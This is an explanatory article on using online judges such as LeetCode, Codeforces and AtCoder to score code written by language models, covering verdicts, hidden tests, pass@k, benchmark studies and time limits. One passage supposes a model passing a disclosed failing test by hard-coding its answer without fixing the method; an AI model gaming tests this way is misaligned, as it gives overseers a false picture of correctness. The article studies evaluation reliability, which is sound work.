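# LeetCode and other online judges as ground truth for code written by language models

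## How an online judge decides whether a program passes

An online judge is a website that automatically marks programs users write to solve a given problem. It compiles the submitted source code, runs it on inputs the user cannot see, under limits on time and memory, and returns a short verdict such as "accepted" or "wrong answer". The best-known judges include LeetCode, where people practise for job interviews, and Codeforces and AtCoder, which hold regular contests. According to *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2016), such systems go back to Stanford University in 1961, though the name dates only from 2001. The University of Valladolid in Spain started its judge for a local contest in November 1995 and opened it to users worldwide in April 1997 (Revilla, Manzoor and Liu, 2008, *Competitive Learning in Informatics*).

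Researchers also use these judges to test language models, the AI systems that write text and code. They give a model the problem statement, submit the program it writes, and count the program as correct if the judge accepts it. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) represents the judge as a function that takes generated code and returns one verdict from a short list. How reliable the count is depends on how the judge reaches its verdict.

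### What the setter prepares

In one small problem, a program must read a list of integers and print the largest sum of two elements at different positions. The two elements may be equal. For the list 3, 9, 4, the answer is 13. The problem statement gives constraints, which are limits on the input. Here the list has between 2 and 200,000 integers, each from −2×10^9 to 2×10^9. The statement also limits the program, say to two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory. Codeforces set the same time and memory limits for *Backspace*, a string problem reprinted in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a paper on a program-writing system from DeepMind.

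Users never see most of what the problem setter prepares. The official tests are stored inputs with expected answers, which come from the setter's own program, called the reference solution. *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* (Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues, 2026) advises judges of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) to have different people independently write several reference solutions, in at least two families of programming languages. A mistake in one solution then has a good chance of showing up as a disagreement with another. The guidelines also recommend writing programs that should fail, to check that the tests catch them.

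A validator is a program that checks each test input against the constraints. For the sum problem, it would read the length of the list, check that it is between 2 and 200,000, read exactly that many integers within the permitted range, and check that nothing follows them. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem because, according to its guide, even experienced setters get inputs wrong, as happened at the ICPC World Finals in 2007. An invalid input can make a correct program fail. For example, a program might store each element as a 32-bit integer, whose maximum is 2,147,483,647, and add the elements in 64 bits. It would handle every valid list correctly but fail on a test that contained the number 3,000,000,000.

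The judge also needs a way to check outputs. The sum problem has one right answer for each input, so the judge can compare the program's output directly with the expected answer. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) allow extra spaces but little else, so a misspelling or a leftover debugging message makes the output wrong. Other problems have several valid outputs, and the glossary in *CodeContests+* (2025), a dataset paper, explains that the stored answer is typically just one of them. For these problems, the setter writes a checker, a program that decides whether an output is right.

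If the sum problem asked for the positions of the two elements, it would need a checker. The checker would confirm that both positions exist and differ, add up the elements there, and compare the total with the reference solution's. In a guide for Codeforces setters, Zlobober warns that it is easy to forget the case where the user has found a better answer than the setter. A careless checker returns "wrong answer" in this case, but it should report a failure of the judging itself so that the jury can investigate.

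### From submission to verdict

*How judging is done*, a help page from the online judge Kattis, describes the usual process. The judge compiles the source code, then runs the program on the first test and stops it if it takes too long or uses too much memory. If the program finishes normally, the judge checks the output. If the output is correct, the judge restarts the program on the next test. The tests always run in the same order, and the judge stops at the first error and reports it.

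AtCoder's *Glossary* and *AutoCode* (2025), a paper on using language models to set contest problems, both show that platforms define the main verdicts in nearly the same way.

| Verdict | What happened | A program for the sum problem that would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile error | The code did not compile, so no test ran | One with a missing semicolon |
| Runtime error | The program crashed on some test | One that writes the whole list into an array with room for 1,000 numbers |
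| Time limit exceeded | The program ran too long on some test | One that tries every pair |
| Memory limit exceeded | The program used too much memory on some test | One that stores the sum of every pair, about 160 gigabytes |
| Wrong answer | The program finished within the limits, but some output was wrong | One that adds in 32-bit integers |
| Accepted | Every output was right and within the limits | The program below |

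This C++ program is correct:

```cpp
#include <iostream>

int main() {
    int n;
    long long largest, x;
    long long best = -4000000000;   // no pair can sum to less
    std::cin >> n >> largest;
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {
        std::cin >> x;
        if (largest + x > best) best = largest + x;
        if (x > largest) largest = x;
    }
    std::cout << best;
}
```

The program goes through the list once, keeping track of the largest number and the best sum so far. It needs to pair each new number only with the largest one before it, since no other earlier number could give a larger sum.

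A more obvious program tries every pair, with one loop inside another. Its answers are right. But 200,000 numbers form 200,000 × 199,999 / 2 pairs, about 2×10^10, and at a billion pairs a second the run would take twenty seconds. The judge returns "time limit exceeded", provided that some test is long enough. A list of 1,000 numbers has only 499,500 pairs, which take a fraction of a second. If the official tests held nothing longer, the judge would accept the program. That is a slow acceptance: the answers are right, but the program breaks the intended limit and no test is large enough to show it. (Setters try to place the time limit between the programs they want to pass and those they want to fail.)

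The next fault comes from changing `long long` to `int` in the line that declares `largest` and `x`, which makes the program add in 32 bits. Every element still fits, but a sum may not. Given 2,000,000,000 twice, the program should print 4,000,000,000 but will typically print −294,967,296, because the result wraps around. The judge then returns "wrong answer". Almost any long random list exposes this fault, because it will contain two numbers that add up to more than 2,147,483,647. The fault cannot occur in Python, where integers grow as needed.

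If the program uses `long long` again but starts `best` at 0 instead of −4,000,000,000, it prints the right answer whenever some pair has a sum of zero or more, and otherwise it prints 0. For the list −5, −2, −8, it prints 0 when it should print −7. This mistake is easy to make because a running maximum often starts at zero.

Random lists rarely expose this bug. If a setter draws n numbers evenly from the whole range, every pair has a negative sum only if all the numbers are negative, or if exactly one is positive and it is closer to zero than any of the others. Each case has a probability of about 1 in 2^n, so the combined probability is about 1 in 2^(n−1). That is 1 in 512 for ten numbers, and for 200,000 numbers it will never happen in practice. Unless someone deliberately adds such a list, the judge accepts the program. This is why Verhoeff and colleagues tell setters to include special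 and boundary cases alongside normal ones.

A verdict describes the symptom of a fault, and the same fault can produce different verdicts. Kattis warns that a program which asks for too much memory may get "runtime error", because it crashes when the request fails. On LeetCode, a program can get "time limit exceeded" because a logic error makes it return a linked list (a chain of items) that loops back on itself, even though its algorithm may be fast enough. The verdict can also depend on the order of the tests. A program that tries all pairs and adds in 32 bits will get "wrong answer" if a short list of large numbers comes first, and "time limit exceeded" if a long list does. Besides the verdict, Codeforces records how many tests the program passed and the most time and memory it used on any one of them.

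### Whole programs and single functions

Codeforces and AtCoder take a whole program like the one above, which reads its input and prints its output. LeetCode asks for less. Its editor opens with a template for the problem in the chosen language, and the user fills in a function. LeetCode's own "driver code" surrounds that function, passes it the input as parameters and collects the value it returns. For the sum problem the template might look like this:

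```cpp
long long largestPairSum(vector<int>& nums) {
    // the user's code goes here
}
```

The format prevents most mistakes in reading input and printing output, but it can also reveal something about the answer. On LeetCode an ordinary integer has 32 bits and a long one has 64, so when a problem asks for a sum, a long return type is a hint that the sum may not fit in 32 bits. "Run Code" runs the function only on example inputs, which the user can change. "Submit" runs it on the official tests, and LeetCode's *Start your Coding Practice* mentions "hundreds of thousands" of them.

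### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

Suppose the program that starts at zero meets the list −5, −2, −8 and prints 0. That settles the matter: the program is wrong, however many other tests it passes. The inference needs two things, a valid input and a right expected answer, and the validator and the reference solution are there to supply them. (When a program runs out of time, the failure shows only that it missed the limit on the judge's machine. The answer it was working towards may have been right.)

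Passing every test does not prove that a program is correct on inputs outside the stored tests. There are about 1.6×10^19 possible inputs with just two numbers, so even hundreds of thousands of tests cover only a tiny fraction of them. A pass can still be good evidence, depending on which mistakes the setter anticipated when choosing the tests. People who run judges know this. Verhoeff and colleagues write that they want formally correct programs but have to rely on testing. Kattis explains that "accepted" means the program solved the problem "as far as we could tell".

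Wrong programs that pass a judge's tests inflate the scores of language models. *OJBench* (2025), a set of contest problems for testing models, reports that every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem grew. Adding tests cannot raise a score, but the drop shows that even the strongest models had written some wrong programs that passed the smaller test sets.

A judge can therefore err in two ways. It can accept a wrong program (a false acceptance), as happens with the zero-start program when no test has only negative sums. It can also reject a correct program (a false rejection), for example because a test input breaks the constraints or a checker rejects a valid output. Official tests miss some wrong programs, though how many varies a good deal.

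Research papers use "false positive" and "false negative" inconsistently. For Li and colleagues, a false positive is a wrong program that the tests accept, and *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of drawing many programs from one model, uses the term the same way. *Codehacks* (2025), which collects inputs that break submitted programs, calls this a false negative, as did *Semi-Supervised Verified Feedback Generation* (2016). In *CP-Agent* (2026), a paper on a program-writing agent, a false positive is a correct program that fails faulty generated tests. The meaning depends on what each paper takes as the "positive" result. A false positive is a wrong program that was accepted if the positive result is acceptance, but a correct program reported as faulty if the positive result is the discovery of a bug. *CodeHacker* (2026) applies the terms to checkers, where a false positive is an invalid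 output that the checker accepts.

### From verdicts to a score

Researchers turn verdicts into a score with a measure called pass@k. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with one sampled program, and pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled programs passes. Language models usually give different programs on different tries, so an estimate from a single batch of k would be noisy. Huang and colleagues use the standard remedy: draw n programs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the number c that pass, and compute

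pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that all fail. The fraction is the chance that k programs chosen at random all fail, so 1 minus the fraction is the chance that at least one passes.

Suppose a model had written the four programs for the sum problem: the correct one, the one that tries all pairs, the one that overflows and the one that starts at zero. With thorough tests, only the first passes, so c is 1, pass@1 is 1/4 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 1/2. Without the tests in which every pair has a negative sum, the program that starts at zero also passes. The same four programs then give a c of 2, a pass@1 of 1/2 and a pass@2 of 1 − 1/6, or 5/6.

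Pass@k also assumes that someone may submit all k programs and keep any that the judge accepts. Contests penalize wrong submissions, so Li and colleagues also report a stricter measure, n@k, in which the system draws k programs but may submit only n of them. (This n is the number of submissions, not the number of samples as in the formula.) They mostly allow ten submissions, which the system has to choose without seeing the hidden tests.

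## Submitting generated code to a judge and what the verdicts show

To get a verdict on a model's program, a researcher copies a problem from the judge's website into a prompt, runs the model, extracts the program from the reply and submits it. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, did this for 728 LeetCode problems in five programming languages, using GPT-3.5, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. Each prompt contained the problem text, examples with their answers, LeetCode's function template, and an instruction to write the code in a particular language. They started a new conversation for each combination of problem and language so that one problem could not influence the next. Because OpenAI limited how fast they could query the model, they generated only one program for each of the 3,640 prompts, so pass@1 is the share of programs that LeetCode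 accepts.

Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2023) did the same kind of work by hand in *Unmasking the giant*. They pasted 723 LeetCode problems into ChatGPT, once with GPT-3.5 and once with GPT-4, and pasted the resulting Python programs into LeetCode. Working manually let them spot incomplete replies.

Small details of this procedure can decide the verdict. In 29 of Liu and colleagues' cases, GPT-3.5 generated a program with its own `main` function, which did not compile because LeetCode's driver code already has one. On Codeforces, a C++ solution would fail without a `main` function.

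The results also depend on how much of the problem the model sees. Arefin and colleagues ran a second experiment on 673 problems, leaving out the constraints and the examples. For the sum problem, the model would not be told that a list can have 200,000 numbers, which rules out trying every pair. On problems published before September 2021, when the models' training data ended, both models did about as well as with the full text. On later problems they still solved 10 to 19%. Arefin and colleagues suspect that the models had partly memorized the older problems and partly filled the gaps from general knowledge.

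### What the platform discloses

Along with the verdict, LeetCode reports how many tests the program passed. After a wrong answer, it can also show the input the program failed on, the program's output and the expected output. After a compile error, it shows the compiler's message and the line number. It does not publish the rest of its official tests.

One problem in Liu and colleagues' set asks for a function that labels a box "Bulky", "Heavy", "Both" or "Neither" from its dimensions and mass. GPT-3.5's program stored the label in a single variable and then checked whether that variable equalled both "Bulky" and "Heavy", which is impossible. LeetCode returned the four numbers of a failing test, the program's answer, "Bulky", and the right answer, "Both". These details show which part of the program to check. For the sum program that starts at zero, a bare "wrong answer" leaves many possible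 causes open, but the list −5, −2, −8, with the program's output of 0 and the right answer of −7, is almost enough to identify the mistake.

If the model may try again, each failing input it sees leaves one fewer hidden test. A program could even pass the disclosed test by returning −7 for that exact list, without fixing the method. It would still fail on other lists with only negative sums, if the official tests contain any. An acceptance on the fifth try is therefore weaker evidence than an acceptance on the first, and a score means little unless the researchers state how many tries they allowed and what the model saw between them.

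Liu and colleagues tested how much this feedback helped by sending the failing test or error message back to GPT-3.5 and asking for a corrected program, for up to five rounds. For wrong answers, they used all the failed programs from 50 randomly chosen problems. For compile and runtime errors, they left out replies that contained only an empty function.

| First verdict | Programs retried | Accepted within five rounds |
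|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Compile error | 156 | 40 (26%) |
| Runtime error | 184 | 52 (28%) |
| Time limit exceeded | 140 | 44 (31%) |

Of the 25 wrong answers that were repaired, 16 were on easy problems and 21 took a single round. More rounds helped little. LeetCode accepted only two of ten unrepaired programs that Liu and colleagues gave up to ten rounds each. A failing input shows one case that the program gets wrong, but GPT-3.5 often needed a better algorithm, which the input does not supply.

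### Choosing which programs to submit

A system can also improve its score by choosing well which programs to submit. Under n@k, it can submit only n of its k programs. If it chooses at random, n@k equals pass@n, because picking n of k samples at random is equivalent to generating only n samples. If it always picks a correct program when it has one, n@k equals pass@k.

A system can choose well among the four programs for the sum problem without seeing the official tests, by comparing their outputs. On the list −5, −2, −8, three programs print −7 and the one that starts at zero prints 0, so the system discards that one. On a list with 2,000,000,000 twice, the program that overflows prints a different sum from the others, so the system discards it too. The correct program and the slow one that tries every pair remain, so the system is sure to solve the problem with two submissions, whereas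 two random picks from the original four would solve it half the time. If the system also times both programs on a long list, it needs only one submission. The method fails when most of the programs share a mistake, because the majority is then wrong.

### Submitting to Codeforces itself

Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025) built *CodeElo*, a benchmark that tests models by submitting their code to Codeforces. They took 387 problems from 54 contests held between May and November 2024, asked each model for a C++ program, and had a bot submit it to the website. A model got up to eight attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved only if a program passed every test.

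Live submission gives researchers the official tests, the platform's own machines, and its checkers, all of which are hard to reproduce elsewhere. Quan and colleagues estimate that about 30% of problems have more than one valid output and so need a checker. They describe their method as having "zero false positives", meaning that no wrong programs pass. That is true only if "correct" is defined as accepted by Codeforces, because CodeElo counts a program as correct even when the official tests miss a fault in it.

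The benchmark then turns verdicts into a rating that can be compared with people's. Codeforces gives its users Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will do better. For each contest, Quan and colleagues work out the place m that the model would have taken among the human participants, then find the rating r that satisfies

m = sum over human participants i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

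Here r_i is the rating of participant i, and each term is the chance that this participant finishes ahead of the model. That chance is 1/2 for someone with the same rating as the model and 10/11 for someone rated 400 points higher. The sum is the number of people expected to finish ahead. Strictly, m − 1 people finish ahead of place m, but the difference is small in a large contest. The model's overall rating is the average across contests.

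The best model tested, OpenAI's o1-mini, reached a rating of 1578, ahead of about 89% of human participants. It solved 27% of the problems with one attempt and 40% with eight. GPT-4o, a widely used model that did not reason at length before answering, reached 668, ahead of about 22%. These models date from 2024, and newer ones perform far better. Most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, but averaging over 54 contests reduced this to about 50.

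Some of the rules affect the comparison with people. The models lost points for failed attempts, as human contestants do. But Quan and colleagues assumed that a model answers within the first minute, so they deducted no points for time. They also dropped the hardest division of contests, because most models failed even its easiest problems.

Every model that Quan and colleagues compared in both Python and C++ got a higher rating in C++, which runs faster and so fits more easily within a time limit. When left to choose, nearly all the models wrote Python more than 95% of the time, whereas 201 of the 250 human submissions sampled were in C++.

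### Why these experiments are hard to repeat

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CodeArena* that LeetCode has no API for submitting code. Researchers therefore automate a web browser with tools such as Selenium, or paste in programs by hand, as Arefin and colleagues did. Either way, testing many samples from many models is slow.

Codeforces also restricts the use of AI in live contests, so Quan and colleagues write that their method is for past contests only. They chose eight attempts per problem partly to avoid slowing the platform for its users. They held back their submission software until they had assessed the risks and asked Codeforces for permission, and advised other researchers to build their own in the meantime, which anyone who wanted to check their ratings would have to do first.

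A platform can change its hidden tests, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. If a team reruns a model on the same problems a year later and gets a lower score, the new programs may be worse, or the platform may have added tests that catch more faults. Resubmitting the original programs would help to show which happened, but Du and colleagues note that most benchmarks record only the final scores and discard the programs.

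CodeArena is a separate online judge that accepts automatic submissions and makes its tests and the submitted programs public. It cannot use the official tests, so it runs new ones from generators that GPT-4o wrote. Other benchmarks, such as LiveCodeBench, also run tests on their own machines. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but the verdicts no longer come from the platform.

### Which faults the verdicts exposed

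The table shows the percentage of GPT-3.5's programs that received each verdict in 2023, according to Liu and colleagues' results. LeetCode reports no compile errors for Python or JavaScript.

| Verdict | C | C++ | Java | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 31.3 | 44.8 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| Wrong answer | 34.6 | 34.0 | 37.6 | 38.1 | 41.6 |
| Compile error | 21.9 | 14.0 | 7.7 | – | – |
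| Time limit exceeded | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Runtime error | 8.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

These averages combine very different results for old and new problems. LeetCode accepted 68% of the programs for problems published before 2022, but only 20% for later ones. For hard problems, the figures were 40% and 0.7%. The older problems and their solutions were probably in GPT-3.5's training data, an overlap researchers call contamination. Some of the failures also suggest this. One newer problem requires a function named `makeSimilar`, but GPT-3.5 called it `minOperations`, the name used in an older LeetCode problem.

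Wrong answers were the most common failure in every language. To find the causes, two graduate students read the 157 wrong-answer programs from the retry experiment. They agreed on 115 and settled the rest by discussion. In 62 programs, the algorithm did not fit the problem at all, so fixing them would mean starting again. Another 51 needed changes to more than five lines in several places. The remaining 44 had smaller faults, such as a wrong operator or a misplaced block of code. The program that labels boxes belongs to a group where the general idea was right but the code did not implement it.

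Only 6 of the 314 compile errors were plain syntax errors. In 159 cases, the model had returned LeetCode's template with an empty function. Besides the 29 programs with a second `main`, another 12 used the wrong function name. The more ordinary mistakes included 46 calls to functions that the program never defined, mostly because the model had confused C with C++.

Liu and colleagues also sorted all 194 runtime errors by the message that LeetCode returned:

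| Fault | Programs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Index out of bounds | 43 | The program read or wrote past the end of a list or array |
| Heap buffer overflow | 39 | It went past the end of a block of memory it had reserved |
| Integer overflow | 23 | A result was too large for its type |
| Type error | 21 | It applied an operation to the wrong kind of value, such as division to text |
| Null pointer | 14 | It followed a reference that pointed to nothing |
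| Wrong function name | 13 | LeetCode's driver code could not find the function |
| Empty function | 10 | The model returned only the template |
| Endless recursion | 7 | A function kept calling itself |
| Other | 24 | Bad values, undeclared variables, division by zero and similar faults |

The three largest groups make up more than half of the total and occurred mainly in C, C++ and Java. Type errors were the most common kind in Python and JavaScript. The table also shows that verdicts depend on the language and the judge. An empty function causes a compile error in C but a runtime error in Python. LeetCode reported 23 integer overflows as runtime errors, but a judge that lets the number wrap around would return "wrong answer" for them.

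The 140 programs that ran out of time did so for several reasons. Some used a suitable algorithm but implemented it inefficiently, for example by subtracting repeatedly where a single remainder operation would do. Others used a correct method that was far too slow, such as checking every number up to n to count those whose digits are all different. Still others were wrong. One program, meant to divide students into groups, could reach a state in which it added nobody to a group and looped forever.

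### A verdict names only the first failure

Like Kattis, LeetCode stops at the first failed test, so it may miss failures on later tests. The retries show how often this could happen. GPT-3.5 fixed the compilation error in 115 programs, but LeetCode accepted only 40 of them, and the other 75 gave a wrong answer or ran out of time. The model also fixed the runtime error in 143 programs, but 91 of those still failed in one of these two ways. Of the 96 programs that ran out of time and never passed, 64 ended up with a wrong answer. The model may have introduced some of these faults while rewriting the code. But a program that does not compile never runs, so its first verdict cannot show whether its algorithm works.

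The same rule changes the meaning of a finding by Arefin and colleagues. They examined programs that ran without crashing but gave wrong answers, and recorded the share of tests each one passed. For problems on algorithms and data structures, between 54% and 70% of these programs passed at most a fifth of the tests, depending on the model and on whether the problems were old or new. Only 2% to 13% passed more than nine tenths. They concluded that the wrong programs were mostly far from correct.

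However, if the judge stops at the first failure, the number of tests passed shows only how early that failure came. Suppose the sum problem has 100 tests and only the fifth is a list of negative numbers. The program that starts at zero passes the first four tests and fails the fifth, so LeetCode reports 4 out of 100. If all the tests had run, it would have passed 99, and changing one number would fix it. Liu and colleagues therefore treat LeetCode's count as a lower bound. They also read the 157 wrong-answer programs and found that 113 of them (72%) needed a new algorithm or extensive changes, which is better evidence for the same conclusion.

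Arefin and colleagues' comparison with people is also easy to misread. On algorithm problems from after September 2021, LeetCode accepted 11% of GPT-3.5's programs and 23% of GPT-4's, with one try per problem, against 44% for humans. The human figure is the share of all submissions that LeetCode accepted, not the share of problems that a typical user solves. A person who fails three times and then succeeds has solved the problem, but only 25% of their submissions were accepted.

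### Contest results in 2026

By 2026, the best systems could beat the strongest human contestants on previously unseen problems. These results are reported as scores, so they do not show what was wrong with the programs that failed.

OpenAI entered a system in an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which it sponsored. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems worth 8,300 points in total. The system solved all five, while the runner-up scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that two of the problems went unsolved by all 12 human finalists in seven hours.

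After two hours, the system had made several failed attempts on the two problems worth the most points, and it took about three hours to solve one of them. AtCoder judged submissions during the contest, so the system could submit another program after one failed. Each wrong attempt added five minutes to its penalty, but AtCoder uses penalties only to separate contestants with equal scores. The failures therefore did not affect its place.

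A system from the chip maker Nvidia did similarly well on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for school students. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best score among the nearly 400 human participants was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

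The IOI gives partial credit, which makes its feedback more useful than a single verdict. Each problem has several subtasks with different constraints, and a program earns points for each subtask whose tests it passes. If the sum problem had a subtask with at most 1,000 numbers, the program that tries every pair would earn that subtask's points but fail the one with 200,000 numbers. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem, at most one per minute.

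For each problem, Nvidia's system wrote up to 200 programs in each of the first four rounds and 1,000 in the fifth. To choose among them, the model wrote test generators and validators, and the system ran every compiled program on 100 valid inputs. Each round, it submitted ten programs that differed from one another, then put the subtask scores and three of the earlier programs into the prompts for the next round. In total it could write 1,800 programs for a problem and submit 50, which resembles n@k except that the later choices drew on results from the judge.

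The system had the same time and submission limits as the students and no internet access, but it used up to 760 of Nvidia's GPUs at once. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. Ficek and colleagues later ran a more general version of the system five times on the same problems. Those runs averaged 521.7, also above the best human score, though the lowest scored 495.0, slightly below it.

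Their earlier tests on the 2025 IOI problems show roughly how much repeated submission adds. A version of the model averaged 304 points when it submitted one program per problem. It scored 505 with 200 submissions per problem and no feedback, counting the best result on each subtask. With five rounds of feedback, it scored 502 using 50 submissions per problem. Selection and feedback together therefore cut the number of submissions by about three quarters, although the system still had to write up to 1,000 programs per problem to choose which to submit.

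The same model improved much less on the 2025 finals of the ICPC, the university contest. It solved an average of 9.0 of the 12 problems after one round and 9.6 after two, then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail verdict gives the model less information than subtask scores do. The scoring probably explains part of the difference too, because an IOI program earns points for each subtask it solves, while an ICPC program earns nothing until it passes every test.

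## Time and memory limits as a test of efficiency

A time limit catches a slow method only if some test is large enough. The required size depends on the limit and on how quickly each method's running time grows.

A program can also solve the sum problem by sorting the list and adding the last two numbers. Good sorting methods take about n × log₂ n steps for n numbers, where log₂ n is roughly how many times one must halve n to reach 1. A program that compares every number with every other takes about n² steps. At a billion steps a second, the times are:

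| Length of list (n) | n × log₂ n steps | Time | n² steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.00001 s | 1 million | 0.001 s |
| 20,000 | 290,000 | 0.0003 s | 400 million | 0.4 s |
| 200,000 | 3.5 million | 0.0035 s | 40 billion | 40 s |

A two-second limit distinguishes the two methods only on the longest list. On that list, the sorting program would still pass if it took 500 times as long, while the other program would have to run 20 times as fast to pass.

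### How setters choose a limit

In practice, setters time real programs instead of counting steps. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023) turns this into a rule. The setter supplies programs that should pass and, optionally, some that should run out of time. If T_pass is the time of the slowest program that should pass, and T_slow is the time of the fastest program that should not, the limit must satisfy

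2 × T_pass ≤ limit and 1.5 × limit ≤ T_slow

By default, the limit is the smallest whole number of seconds that meets both conditions. If the slowest good program takes 0.8 seconds, the limit is 2 seconds, and every program meant to fail must take at least 3 seconds.

These margins protect good programs from small differences in speed, but they also let some slower ones pass. In this example, a program can take two and a half times as long as the slowest reference solution and still pass. The legacy version of Kattis' *Problem Package Format* allows more time, with a default multiplier of 5 instead of 2. If the setter supplies no slow program, the format treats T_slow as infinite, so no check confirms that the limit rejects slow programs.

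Time limits vary from problem to problem. ICPC Latin American Regional Contests' *Time Limits for the Contest Session* (2024) gives half a second for nine of its twelve problems, and the longest limit is 5.5 seconds. These limits apply to each test separately, so one demanding test is enough to fail a slow program, but a thousand small tests may all pass even if their combined running time exceeds the limit.

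Whether a memory limit rejects an inefficient program also depends on the size of the tests. A program that stores a four-byte number for every pair of positions in a list of 5,000 items needs 100 megabytes, which fits within a 256-megabyte limit.

### When the largest input is not the worst

Large test inputs may not be enough to expose a slow program. Quicksort, a common sorting method, picks one element, splits the rest of the list into smaller and larger numbers, and sorts each part the same way. A simple version always picks the first element. On a random list of 200,000 numbers, it makes about five million comparisons. On a list that is already in order, it makes 20 billion, because each split removes only one element. A problem setter could therefore include a hundred random lists of the maximum length and still not catch this program.

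Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, found a real case with a model they had trained to look for inputs that break programs. The program had scored full marks on a problem from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), a contest for school students. The problem involves up to 200,000 cows, each with a strategy for a game like rock, paper, scissors. After the main calculation, the program put cows with the same strategy into groups and ran a loop c² times for each group of c cows. The cost of that loop depends on how the cows are grouped:

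| 200,000 cows divided into | Steps in the loop | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 groups of 1 | 200,000 | 0.0002 s |
| 2,000 groups of 100 | 20 million | 0.02 s |
| 20 groups of 10,000 | 2 billion | 2 s |
| 1 group of 200,000 | 40 billion | 40 s |

Every row has the maximum number of cows. The model gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy. This input is valid, and its answer is zero because every game is a tie. Deng and colleagues ran the program on it, and the program exceeded the time limit. No official test had contained such a group, so USACO had given full marks to a program that was too slow. The model had first compared the program with a simple solver on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answers. It found the fault only when it examined the running time and identified the loop in the code.

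Which inputs are slowest depends on the program. *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) therefore defines a stress test as a set of valid inputs that maximizes the average running time of a given program. Problem setters, however, must choose their tests before they see the submissions. They can guess at common slow methods, but few would expect someone to solve the hard part and then add a needless quadratic loop.

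Test generators can make large inputs more likely to expose slow code by varying their structure. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to combine the maximum size with an extreme structure, such as a tree that forms one long chain. Size is still a good starting point. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) used counts of instructions, memory accesses and similar events to measure how tests for 99 LeetCode problems loaded a processor. For the typical problem, input size had a correlation of 0.94 with the main pattern in those measurements. The average was lower, at 0.82, so size was a much poorer guide on some problems.

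### Hardware, load and language

The same program can run faster on one machine than on another. When Codeforces upgraded its servers, it began doubling the measured time for older problems whose settings nobody had updated, so a run of 400 milliseconds counts as 800. This keeps the old limits roughly as strict as before, but not exactly, because the new servers don't speed up every program by the same factor.

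Server load can also affect the verdict. A Codeforces user called 9.86960440109 reported that a program ran out of time in a contest but passed when resubmitted unchanged. Another user replied that running times could vary by 300 milliseconds, usually because of server load. These are anecdotes, but Deng and colleagues were concerned enough about the risk to judge each accepted program in their benchmark several times.

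Judges also prevent programs from saving time by using several processors. IOI 2025's *Contest Rules* add up the time of all threads, so two threads that each run for five seconds count as ten seconds. ICPC's (2024) technical notes for a regional contest in Hong Kong restrict each program to a single processor.

The programming language can make a much larger difference. On one task that builds many binary trees, Rua and colleagues found that the median Python program took about 51 times as long as the median C++ program. At that ratio, the sorting program would still need only 0.18 seconds in Python for 200,000 numbers. But if the intended method took n × √n steps, or about 90 million, it would finish in 0.09 seconds in C++ and 4.6 seconds in Python, so a two-second limit would reject the Python version even though its method is good. In *Judging Details 2021* (2022), the judges of one contest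 say that they solved every problem in C++ and Java, but do not guarantee that Python can pass.

A judge can allow more time for slow languages or set one limit that suits them all. A single limit weakens the test for fast languages. Under Kattis' rule, a Python reference solution that takes 4 seconds leads to a limit of at least 8 seconds. A C++ program could then use a much less efficient algorithm and still finish in time, unless the problem setter had included a program using that algorithm among those that should fail. With separate limits, a Python program can run longer than a C++ program and still be accepted. Either way, models can be compared fairly only if they write in the same language.

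Under ICPC's Hong Kong notes, every language has the same memory limit, and the Python interpreter or the Java runtime counts towards it. Python and Java programs therefore have less memory left for their own data.

### LeetCode's runtime and percentile figures

When LeetCode accepts a program, it also reports the running time, the memory used and a percentile, which is the share of accepted submissions that ran more slowly. Researchers have used these figures to rank models by the speed of their code.

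*A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (Coignion, Quinton and Rouvoy, 2024) tested whether LeetCode's performance figures are reliable enough to measure the efficiency of generated code. It covered GitHub Copilot and 17 open models on 204 problems published from January 2023 onwards. Each open model wrote ten Python programs per problem at each of six settings of temperature, which controls how random the output is. Copilot wrote ten per problem at its default temperature. The prompts left out the problems' constraints, including the limits on input size.

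Coignion and colleagues needed large inputs to time the programs on their own machines. They altered correct programs to fail only when the input exceeded a certain size, so that LeetCode would show the failing input. They collected three inputs per problem this way, most with more than 100,000 elements.

Of the 210,120 generated programs, the researchers kept those that LeetCode accepted or stopped for exceeding its time limit, then ran them on large inputs. They discarded 4,863 that took more than ten seconds and 67 that failed for other reasons. That left 7,481, or 3.6% of those generated.

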